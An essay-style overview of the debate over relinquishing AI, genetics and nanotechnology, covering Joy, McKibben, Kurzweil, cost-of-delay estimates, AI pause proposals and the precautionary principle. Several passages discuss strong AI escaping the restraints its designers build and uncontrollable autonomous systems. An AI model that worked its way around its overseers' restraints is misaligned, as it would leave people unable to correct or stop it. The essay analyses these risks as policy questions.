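# Does holding back technology cost lives? The case against relinquishing AI and biotechnology, and the replies

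## Background: the call to give up dangerous technologies

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, or of a whole field of research, because of its dangers. Governments have done this with some weapons. Around 2000, a few writers proposed doing it with civilian science as well, especially genetic engineering, artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Their opponents answered that these fields could also produce cures, and that stopping or slowing them would let people die who could have been saved. The two sides still disagree about whether restraint causes deaths, how many it causes, and what benefits it brings.

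### Joy's proposal

The dispute took its modern form in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent his career building widely used software. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected humans to approach immortality by merging with machines. Joy read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book and was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

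Joy singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including AI), which he called GNR. He thought two properties set them apart from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. The first is self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered microbe or a machine that builds copies of itself can multiply after its release, so a small accident could grow into a large one. The second is that more people could use them. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy argued that GNR technologies would require little besides knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

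Joy warned of a different disaster from each field. Genetics might produce a designed plague, released by accident or by an army or terrorist. Nanotechnology might produce "gray goo", a runaway mass of tiny self-replicating machines that consumes the living world. Robotics might produce an intelligent species that displaces ours, and he thought the computing power for it could exist by 2030. But he also expected genetic engineering to provide treatments for most diseases, and he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care.

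The call to give up these technologies rested on forecasts, some of which have not come true. Joy thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, would come within 20 years. The policy writer James Pethokoukis observes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that such machines remain science fiction and that most real nanotechnology is a branch of materials science. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had objected early on that Joy was asking for the impossible. In *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, a set of excerpts published by the Foresight Institute, he points out that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. He wanted to wait until there was more than imagination to support the dangers.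 Joy argued that with a self-replicating technology, waiting might mean losing the last chance to act. The same disagreement recurs in the later dispute over the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restraint before anyone has proved harm.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He thought that escape into space would leave most people behind, and that the settlers might take the danger with them. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, a shield of nanomachines that would destroy hostile replicators. Joy replied that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that shields against engineered germs and robots raised similar problems. He concluded that we should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous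 by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he never listed what should be given up.

Joy's chief precedent was the decision of the United States to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. As he tells it, the government saw that these weapons were very hard to create but would then be easy to copy, so developing them would arm the country's enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then wrote the renunciation into international law. Joy also cited the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the United States put before the United Nations in June 1946 and which grew out of proposals to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and an arms race followed. Joy concluded that a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

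These precedents do not fully support Joy's argument. They show that states can sometimes agree to renounce a class of weapon, but a state that gives up germ warfare gives up very little that would have cured anybody. Joy recognized part of this problem: GNR technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, and companies, not government laboratories, were developing most of them. Enforcement would therefore require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a scale nobody had tried, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would also have to adopt a code of ethics and be willing to blow the whistle. Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable. He did not try to estimate what the sick might lose in the meantime.

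### McKibben and the idea of "enough"

Three years later, the environmental writer Bill McKibben reached a related conclusion, largely for a different reason. His book *Enough* (2003) covers the same three technologies and repeats the fear of runaway nanomachines, but it is mainly about what happens if the technologies work. If parents buy genes that make their daughter cheerful, McKibben argues, she will never know whether her happiness at sixteen comes from a boy she has met or from a product that a company installed in her cells. He thinks this kind of success would make a life meaningless.

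The title of McKibben's *Enough* refers to his view that people in rich societies have reached a point where more power over their own nature would take away more than it gave. He asks readers to "survey the world we now inhabit and proclaim it good", or at least good enough, in a line quoted in Publishers Weekly's review. He answers the objection that nobody can stop technology with cases in which people did. Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, lists among them the samurai who rejected guns, China's abandonment of advanced sea power, and the Amish, who examine each new device and accept or refuse it by social and spiritual criteria.

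According to The Independent's review of *Enough*, McKibben gives a guarded yes to somatic gene therapy (which alters a patient's cells but not those of the patient's descendants), genetic testing of embryos before implantation, therapeutic cloning and limited uses of nanotechnology. He says "enough" to changes in the human germline (which children would inherit), human clones, the conquest of death and self-replicating nanomachines. His position would therefore lead to fewer deaths than it first seems to. For example, parents who carry a gene for a grave disease could still have a healthy child by choosing among embryos rather than editing them.

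McKibben knew, though, that giving up germline engineering could mean giving up a way to prevent deaths from inherited disease. His childhood friend Kathy died of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs. *Me and My Double Helixes* (Talbott, 2003), a critical essay on the book, describes how McKibben asks himself whether he would accept germline engineering to prevent such a death. He hesitates because he sees no clear line between mending a child's lungs and improving her temper or her brains. Norgaard (2004), who admired the book, worries in *Posthuman Enough?* that thousands of small laboratories could do either job with the same equipment, so a law that allowed correction and forbade enhancement would be hard to enforce. Norgaard still thought the law worth having, since societies forbid murder even though it is easy to commit.

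Talbott also attacks McKibben's premise that an inserted gene would turn a child into an automaton. If it did, the genes she would have had anyway would do the same, and it is hard to see what the engineer would have taken from her. This objection considerably weakens McKibben's case against enhancement, but it does not affect Joy's worry about replicating weapons, which does not depend on a theory of the self.

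In *Not Enough (Yet)*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones disputes the word "enough" itself. He cites calculations by Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and food, that farming without artificial nitrogen fertiliser could feed about 40 percent of the world's population at average diets of the time, or 50 percent if everyone ate frugally. These figures show how many lives depend on a technology already in use, which McKibben was not proposing to dismantle. Jones's stronger point is that the present arrangement cannot continue as it is, because making the fertiliser burns large amounts of fossil fuel and the run-off damages ecosystems. Replacing it will take clean energy and other technologies that did not yet exist. "Enough" may describe the life of a comfortable American, but it is much harder to apply to a world that cannot feed itself sustainably with what it has.

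McKibben had not softened his position by the time he wrote *Falter* (2019), which lists AI and human genetic engineering alongside climate change as threats to humanity's existence, according to Scientific American.

### How much to give up

"Relinquishment" can mean very different things, and Kurzweil's reply to Joy in the autumn of 2000, *Promise + Peril*, sorted the meanings by how much technology would be given up. The broadest is giving up all modern technology. Kurzweil's example of someone who wanted this is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. He held that technology is a single system whose good parts cannot survive without the bad, since advanced medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial economy. On this view, society cannot give up only the dangerous technologies and must either keep the whole system or abandon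 it.

A less sweeping course, broad relinquishment, is to give up whole fields. The usual example is nanotechnology. Kurzweil thinks Joy wanted broad relinquishment, but Joy's text is less definite. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", and his favorable remarks about golden rice do not fit with support for a ban on all genetic engineering.

Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only specific designs or experiments and lets the rest of the field continue. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. In a related idea, the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so its operators can stop it from multiplying by cutting its connection.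 Kurzweil endorsed restraint at this level but rejected it for whole fields, partly because he thought a broad ban would drive the work underground.

McKibben's line cuts across this scale because it depends more on how a technique is used than on which technique it is. He would allow a gene-editing tool to be used in a patient's lungs but forbid using the same tool in an embryo.

The main attraction of a narrow ban is that it sacrifices fewer benefits, but compliance is harder to verify. Joy remarked that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work, and a forbidden design may differ from a permitted one in only a few lines of instructions. A ban on a whole field is easier to police in that respect, but it gives up everything good the field would have produced.

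### The cost of delay

That price is what Joy's critics had in mind. Max More, a philosopher who defends the use of technology to overcome human limits, told him in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that many of the world's six billion people desperately needed the material and medical benefits he proposed to forgo. To find out how much weight the point can bear, one has to put a number on it. In its simplest form the cost of delay is a product of three terms:

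**cost of delay = N × s × T**

N is the number of people a problem kills or harms each year, s is the share of them the technology would have helped, and T is the number of years by which restraint delays the technology's arrival. The result can be a count of deaths or, if N also measures illness, of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit that combines length of life with health. The formula assumes that N and s stay constant and that everyone who could benefit does so as soon as the technology arrives. Real technologies spread slowly, so a careful estimate is made year by year.

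Researchers can often measure N, and a good trial can measure s. T is harder to measure because it depends partly on a date in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restraint. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

In an invented case, a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a new gene therapy would save 20 percent of them. A government halts the research for five years, then lets it resume, and the therapy reaches patients in year 15. These facts are the same in every row below.

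| What would have happened without the halt | Arrival without the halt | Years lost (T) | Deaths due to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs on smoothly | Year 10 | 5 | 100,000 |
| Research finishes early, but no factory can make the therapy until year 14 | Year 14 | 1 | 20,000 |
| A rushed trial kills volunteers, and funders desert the field for years | Year 18 | −3 | −60,000 (the halt saves lives) |

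The length of a ban often differs from the length of the delay it causes, though a critic of the halt will naturally assume they are the same, as in the first row. A ban on something that was stuck for other reasons causes little delay, and a ban that prevents a scandal may even bring the benefit forward. The share can also change. If a cheap drug would have saved half of the same patients anyway, the therapy adds only 10 percent, and every figure in the last column halves.

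The product also leaves out the harm that restraint was meant to prevent. Suppose the halt in the first row also lowered, by one in ten thousand, the chance of an engineered plague that would kill a billion people. That would save 100,000 lives on average, exactly as many as were lost because of the halt. Joy's case depends on small probabilities like this one, which are even harder to measure than T.

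Pethokoukis quotes the economist Eli Dourado, who reckoned in 2022 that bringing mature nanotechnology forward by one year would be worth about a trillion dollars, even if it had only a 1 percent chance of doubling world output. The arithmetic is sound, since world output was then about 100 trillion dollars a year, and 1 percent of that is a trillion. But the estimate gives the value of gaining a year and doesn't show whether a year was lost. Pethokoukis suggests that fears like Joy's may have kept the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, from pursuing Drexler's molecular machines, but he identifies no decision that those fears changed. If engineers couldn't have built the machines anyway, Joy's article did not delay them.

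Weighing the lives lost by holding back a technology against the harm avoided takes several kinds of evidence. Feeding trials and the results of AI in medicine help to show what a technology does for the people who receive it. Case histories, and comparisons between countries that adopted the same technology at different dates, give a rough idea of the years lost. The record of past moratoria shows how long halts last and whether the feared harm was real. Advanced AI is too new to have much of a history, so researchers have to rely on formal models, whose results depend heavily on the risks their builders assume.

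## Kurzweil's argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil argues that giving up whole fields of technology would lead to deaths and also make the dangers worse. Anyone who counts the lives lost while a technology is on hold must also count the harm that the hold prevents, but if Kurzweil is right, there is no overall reduction in danger to weigh against those deaths.

He first made the case in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy. In November 2001 he defended it against Joy and McKibben at Washington National Cathedral, and his answers appeared as *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?* (2001). He gave a short version in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), which he wrote for More's organisation in response to a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The fullest version is chapter 8 of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His chapter "Progress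 and Relinquishment" in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprints the 2004 text.

Kurzweil did not number his premises. Put in order, they are:

1. Disease and poverty still cause vast suffering, and advancing technology can relieve much of it.
2. The benefits and the dangers come from the same research, so nobody can give up a whole field's dangers and keep its benefits.
3. Only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce the relinquishment of whole fields.
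4. Banning a field would drive the work underground, into less responsible hands.
5. A ban would stop responsible scientists from developing defences.

Kurzweil concludes that broad relinquishment would prolong suffering and make the world more dangerous. Joy had already granted much of the first two premises, since he expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases and saw that military and commercial uses overlap. The two disagreed mainly about whether a ban could work and whether it would make anyone safer.

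### What a ban would give up

Kurzweil supports the first premise with a thought experiment. At the cathedral debate, he imagined telling people in the eighteenth century about the weapons to come and the 100 million deaths in two world wars. They might well have chosen to give up the technologies responsible. If they had, he said, life expectancy would have stayed at about 35, and preparing the evening meal would still take hours. He thought a ban in 2001 would likewise condemn billions of people to disease and poverty that technology could relieve.

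The example proves less than it seems to. It compares the present with a world that gave up everything invented since the eighteenth century, while Joy wanted to give up only some technologies in three fields. It also relies on hindsight. Humanity's survival so far does not show that the odds were good when it built nuclear weapons.

The size of the loss also depends on when the benefits would have come. In 2004 Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology would be ubiquitous in about two decades. He expected "nanobots", robots the size of molecules, to destroy germs in the body, repair DNA and reverse ageing. Two decades have passed without them. A ban cannot be blamed for deaths that nanobots would have prevented in years when nobody knew how to build them. A more modest version of the premise is hard to deny, though. By 2000 biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments,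 and many people were still dying of diseases that more research might cure.

Kurzweil argues that the good and bad in technology are entangled, and quotes Kaczynski, whom he at first calls only "one observer", arguing that technology is a single system. He agrees with Kaczynski about the entanglement but not about whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He adds that the shrinking of all technology leads to nanotechnology, and that countless groups pursue it for different reasons, so a government could not close it like a single project. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, gives a simpler example of entanglement: a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital cut off in the rainy season could later carry an explosive to the same hospital.

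Entanglement alone supports neither side. Kaczynski inferred from it that we should abandon the whole technological system, while Kurzweil inferred that we should keep it. Who is right depends on how large the dangers are compared with the benefits.

### Why a ban might not bring safety

Kurzweil told the cathedral audience that enforcing McKibben's "enough" would take a totalitarian government like the one in *Brave New World*, which would use technology to ban further technology. In the 2005 book he calls a worldwide system of this kind the only conceivable way to stop progress in genetics, nanotechnology and AI together. He thinks such a system is unlikely to arise, because cheap communication weakens central control. He credits the failure of the 1991 Soviet coup more to a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers than to Boris Yeltsin on his tank. He also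 sees competition as an obstacle, because a country or company that gave up these technologies would be committing economic suicide.

This argument is convincing against a ban on progress in general, but much less so against a ban on one line of work. Democracies joined the Biological Weapons Convention without becoming police states. Kurzweil's own alternative also needs a good deal of policing. He endorses computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and in the book he adds random blood monitoring around the world for unknown germs. He also expects software to run in people's bodies and brains one day, and says governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He worries about the abuse of such powers, but if a free society can live with these measures, it is hard to argue that inspecting certain laboratories would end freedom.

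Kurzweil's next premise is that forbidden work would continue in secret, free of ethics and regulation, until terrorists and other irresponsible people had a monopoly on deadly expertise. More agrees in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, where he equates unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament. The Soviet Union is a real example of such secret work, though it was a government and not a terrorist cell. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a large germ-weapons programme.

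A ban that some people evade could also stop more of the good than of the harm, which supports Kurzweil's argument. A medicine is hard to develop in secret because it needs trials, factories and doctors willing to prescribe it, while a weapon may need to work only once.

However, people who work in secret depend on the open field for instruments, trained staff and published results, and they would lose much of this if it stopped. How far they could get without it depends on the technique. A small laboratory can alter a microbe, but training a leading AI system takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide.

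Kurzweil's last premise is that defences will improve along with the dangers, so that "blue goo", a police force of nanobots, would fight "gray goo". He thinks people find calls for relinquishment persuasive because they imagine future dangers let loose on today's unprepared world. He adds in the book that scientists who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while bioterrorists do not. Joy had objected that a shield of nanomachines might attack the world it was built to protect. Kurzweil answers that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body, yet nobody would choose to live without one.

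Kurzweil admits he cannot promise that defences will stop all misuse, but his argument requires only that a ban would hurt defenders more than attackers. That is plausible if attackers would ignore the ban and could manage on their own, but much less plausible if they would have copied their methods from published research or bought their tools from ordinary companies.

In nanotechnology the defence may also closely resemble the threat. Kurzweil ends the chapter with an imagined conversation in which Charles Darwin points out that protective nanobots spread through the environment would be equivalent to the first stage of an attack. A hacker could turn the defence into an attack by switching on unlimited replication. Kurzweil's own character replies that "we'll have to be careful about that".

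### What Kurzweil concedes

Kurzweil argues only against broad relinquishment, and he accepts a fair amount of restraint short of that. In the 2005 book he supports the Foresight Institute's rule against devices that can replicate in a natural environment, with exceptions for a planetary immune system, which he thinks will eventually have to copy itself to keep up with an attack, and for self-replicating probes that explore other planetary systems.

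Kurzweil describes safety regulation as essentially fine-grained relinquishment and wants it to continue, though with faster approval of new treatments. He says each genetically modified crop needs safety testing. He also accepts that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" may sometimes be necessary, citing the one in genetics in the 1970s, but he doubts that nanotechnology will need any. He even applies the precautionary principle to particle accelerators. Some people have speculated that very high-energy collisions could start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth and much else. Kurzweil thinks this is very unlikely, but he wants physicists to analyse the risk carefully before trying new classes of experiment.

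Kurzweil's largest concession is about strong AI, by which he means AI at human level and beyond. A secure server can restrain a nanobot because the nanobot is too simple to bypass it. He does not expect any such barrier to hold against a system more intelligent than its designers, and he writes that there is "no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". His alternative, which he admits is vague, is to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, in the hope that machines developed there will share those values.

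The concession greatly weakens the premise about defence for AI. More biological research may produce a vaccine against an engineered germ, so banning it could clearly leave people less protected. If more AI research offers no reliable protection against strong AI, a ban sacrifices much less safety. The case against relinquishing AI then depends mainly on AI's potential benefits and the difficulty of enforcing a ban.

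The computer scientist Bill Hibbard would rather restore the missing premise. His *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* proposes regulating AI and investing in compliant systems that could help find and eliminate noncompliant ones. Hibbard points out that Kurzweil reasons the same way about germs and nanobots, where defence is very difficult but failure would be catastrophic. This plan is more definite than hoping that machines will absorb good values, but it assumes that somebody can build a powerful AI that reliably complies, which Kurzweil did not know how to do.

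### Is the argument consistent?

Kurzweil holds that benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, and also that researchers can give up dangerous designs while keeping the rest of a field. Both claims can be true. General knowledge is hard to divide, since the same chemistry may be behind a medicine and a poison, but designs based on that knowledge are sometimes easier to tell apart. For example, a nanomachine that gets its copying instructions from Merkle's server draws on the same science as one that carries its own, but it is much easier to stop.

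Design rules mainly prevent accidents, however. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says a determined opponent could alter the machine so that it keeps its codes and passes them on, and he compares this to the ease of defeating copy protection on music files. More argues similarly that less cautious or less benevolent developers will refuse to follow even narrow rules.

Some fields also lack a convenient dividing line. A natural virus carries its own instructions, so Merkle's server has no equivalent in ordinary biology. The historian Michael Bess suggests a line for AI in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He would put off systems that are both autonomous and as capable as people, because many of them could be unpredictable, uncontrollable and immensely powerful. The delay would lead to few deaths if narrower tools can deliver most of the medical benefits,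 and many if they can't. In 2024 Kurzweil doubted that anyone could usefully restrict a fundamental AI capability, partly because the basic idea of general intelligence is so broad.

The other apparent contradiction is that Kurzweil calls nanotechnology and strong AI inevitable, yet blames opponents of technology for great losses. It seems odd that people can do so much harm by resisting something they cannot stop. In the 2005 book he claims that activists delayed golden rice by at least five years, that opposition to genetically modified food aid worsened famine in Africa, and that each year of delay in heart disease treatments results in a million American deaths.

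The best answer is that slowing a technology in one place is far easier than stopping it everywhere for good. A campaign might keep a crop out of one country for several years, and a regulator can hold up a drug, even though no campaign could abolish genetic engineering. Kurzweil himself calls the delays temporary. If a disease kills enough people each year, even a short delay leads to many deaths.

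This answer makes him consistent but weakens his point about totalitarianism. If pressure groups and ordinary regulators can delay a technology by years, a democratic government can do so on purpose to gain time to prepare. People who want to slow the technology rather than give it up need only that kind of delay.

Kurzweil could reply that local restraint would cause deaths and add very little safety. If one country holds up a medicine, its own patients die, but if it holds up dangerous research, a plague or a rogue AI created abroad can still reach it. This reply is strong when dozens of countries could build the dangerous technology, but weaker when only two or three can, because an agreement among them is nearly as good as a global one.

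### The computer virus analogy

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the computer virus, a self-replicating human invention that is already in circulation. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but antivirus defences improved, and Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and communication links. He gave no calculation for this figure. In 2001 he added that that year's viruses would have done far more harm to the unprepared networks of six or seven years before. By 2004 he was arguing that responsible people could control viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and that attempts to restrict it would have favoured the attackers.

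Kurzweil anticipates the objection that computer viruses usually don't kill people. He replies that people release harmful software more readily because it isn't lethal, and that society would respond much more strongly to something that was. Both points are reasonable, but a stronger response may still come too late. A user can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, and a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within a day. A vaccine maker has to find a vaccine that works, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to everyone at risk, and anyone who dies in the meantime can't be brought back. Kurzweil recognises that medicine responds more slowly than software, and he blames regulation. Regulation is part of the reason, but even without it a trial takes time to show whether a vaccine protects people.

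Low average damage is also poor evidence about the worst case. Programmers improved their defences over many attacks that the network survived. In the book Kurzweil says we cannot rely on trial and error against existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Yet in the same chapter he expects defences against nanobots to develop as antivirus software did, through incremental responses to each new challenge. That can work only if the early attacks are mild enough to learn from.

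Kurzweil soon made an exception to his view of openness. In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and the US government published its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish". They considered the genome more dangerous than precise plans for an atomic bomb, because using it would require no rare materials such as plutonium, and because the virus could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill one million. They suggested publishing particular insights from the research and sharing the sequence itself only with scientists who offered suitable security assurances. Kurzweil separately urged immediate steps to remove the data (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*,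 2005).

So Joy and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about relinquishing whole fields of technology, agreed on withholding one document. That fits Kurzweil's support for fine-grained relinquishment but is hard to reconcile with his argument that restricting knowledge helps attackers. Supporters of publication argued for openness much as he had for software, saying the data could help scientists around the world detect and defend against future pandemics. Openness probably favours defence when defenders can use new knowledge faster than attackers can, but with a lethal germ they may not be able to.

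The analogy is even weaker for AI. A computer virus follows its author's instructions, but Kurzweil fears that strong AI would work out for itself how to get around its restraints. Antivirus programmers have rarely faced an opponent that understood their defences better than they did.

### The argument in the AI debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he did not sign. He thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion to be practical, and he expected those who paused to fall behind companies or nations that did not. He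 also pointed to the benefits of AI in medicine, education and renewable energy, and wanted a "more tailored" approach to safety.

This argument is milder than the one he made against Joy. He no longer warns of totalitarian government, and he points to commercial and national rivals working in the open rather than terrorists working underground. The proposal was milder too, since a six-month pause on one class of system is much closer to the temporary moratoria Kurzweil had accepted in 2005 than to giving up AI. He had accepted only well-defined moratoria, so his complaint about the criterion matters a good deal, but a clearer threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, would answer it. His appeal to medicine needs more support, because the signatories were not asking anyone to stop using or studying existing systems. He would have to show that a pause in training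 larger general models would have delayed treatments, and by how long.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, made a much more extreme claim in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, in a passage that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces. He said AI could fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that a death is "a form of murder" if an AI whose development was blocked would have prevented it. He also wrote that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

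Andreessen's claim rests almost entirely on the suffering that technology could relieve. By saying "any," he makes no exception for the targeted moratoria and safety rules that Kurzweil accepts. Andreessen also lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among enemy ideas, according to 404 Media's report on the manifesto. Kurzweil takes existential risk seriously. Although people often cast him as the optimist, he wrote in 2000 that in many debates he ended up defending Joy against critics who doubted that the feared technologies were feasible.

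Calling the lost lives murder doesn't change the estimate of how many there would be. It equates failing to create a cure with killing, and by that standard anyone who spends money on something other than medical research could be guilty too. So would people who hurry a dangerous system into use, if it killed anyone. A critic in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The question about medicine is fair, but researchers may want to use general models in medicine, so slowing those models could hold back treatments even if nobody intended it. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about it.

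Kurzweil's essay of June 2024, adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is closer to his critics' views than anything he wrote in 2000. He still thinks AI is very difficult to restrict and still speaks of a moral imperative to realise its promise. But he expects military powers to race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and he warns that a race makes developers more likely to neglect safety. He also welcomes recent government efforts, including the European Union's AI Act and a declaration by 28 countries after a summit in Britain in 2023. He expects policymakers to make mistakes in early regulation and cares most about how quickly they learn from them.

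Kurzweil still hopes that the market will steer AI towards good purposes, since people must accept each step before the next one becomes profitable. Other parts of the essay undermine that hope. Armies do not choose weapons to suit consumers, and he concedes that humans will be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent system's decisions. A buyer can judge whether such a system is useful today without knowing whether it is safe. His other reason for optimism is that humanity has refrained from nuclear war since his childhood. That is a precedent for restraint without world government, but only in using a weapon that several countries had already built.

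By July 2026 some advocates of a slowdown had described how governments might enforce one. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox write that superintelligence arrives in the scenario in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on keeping AI safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would keep building larger systems, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

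Kurzweil's old claim about totalitarianism does not apply to a plan like this, because AI research would continue and existing governments would enforce the limits. His 2023 objection does apply, since a country that cheated could pull ahead, and nobody has yet shown that the two governments would agree or that inspectors could catch a cheat. How many people would die because of the delay depends on which benefits need superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox say that the economy would still grow extremely fast during the slowdown, so many new treatments might come without much delay. Cures that only superintelligence could find would come years later than they might have. If most diseases need such cures, even a successful slowdown could lead to a very large number of deaths, and the risk it removed would have to be large enough to justify them.

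## The dispute over precaution as a rule for decisions

Nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence the way an insurer measures the risk of fire, so a government considering a slowdown has to decide without reliable odds. The precautionary principle is the best-known family of rules for such decisions. Critics such as More blame it for much of the harm that delay causes, while its defenders say the critics attack a version that few people hold.

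### The weak form and the strong form

Regulators once dismissed many early warnings because nobody had proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle.

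The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against the threat.

The Wingspread Statement of 1998, drawn up by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further. It says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, the measures need not be cost-effective, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity. The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including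 no action. Critics often leave out this requirement when they quote the statement, though examining the alternatives would reveal some of the drawbacks of restraint.

A weak form of the precautionary principle permits restraint without proof of harm, while a strong form requires restraint. The Rio Declaration is the usual example of the weak form, which requires very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a company that takes no precautions still complies with Rio as long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse.

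Turner and Hartzell build on the philosopher Neil Manson, who found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts to specify: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what to do about it. Depending on how one specifies them, the principle might mean more research into a serious danger backed by good evidence, or a ban on anything that could conceivably hurt someone. The Wingspread statement leaves all three vague. Its "precautionary measures" could mean abstaining from an activity, making an accident less likely, limiting the damage or preparing to repair it. Broad relinquishment is abstention, while the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that replicate in nature makes one kind of accident less likely.

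### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he considers sensible and close to a truism. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that this rule "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create possible risks too.

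Sometimes the risk of precaution is a lost benefit. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them, and a ban on genetically modified (GM) food could deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier crops. A restriction can also replace one danger with another. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. Sunstein also discusses a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year it would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and about 110 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and lead people to dig wells whose water contained even more arsenic.

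If a halt to research might lead to deaths, a rule against every possible harm forbids the halt as well as the research. Sunstein concludes that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot settle whether the research should go ahead, so anyone who gets an answer from it must be ignoring some of the risks. He thinks psychology explains which risks people ignore. People dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a death caused by a new drug matters more to them than a death from lack of it. Many also believe that nature is benign, and they tend to focus on vivid dangers without considering how likely they are.

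Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Alan Randall's objection that the paralysis Sunstein describes depends on two hidden assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. But most versions require a severe threat, and in many historical cases one risk was much larger than the other. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which Sunstein mostly praises, tell officials to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction.

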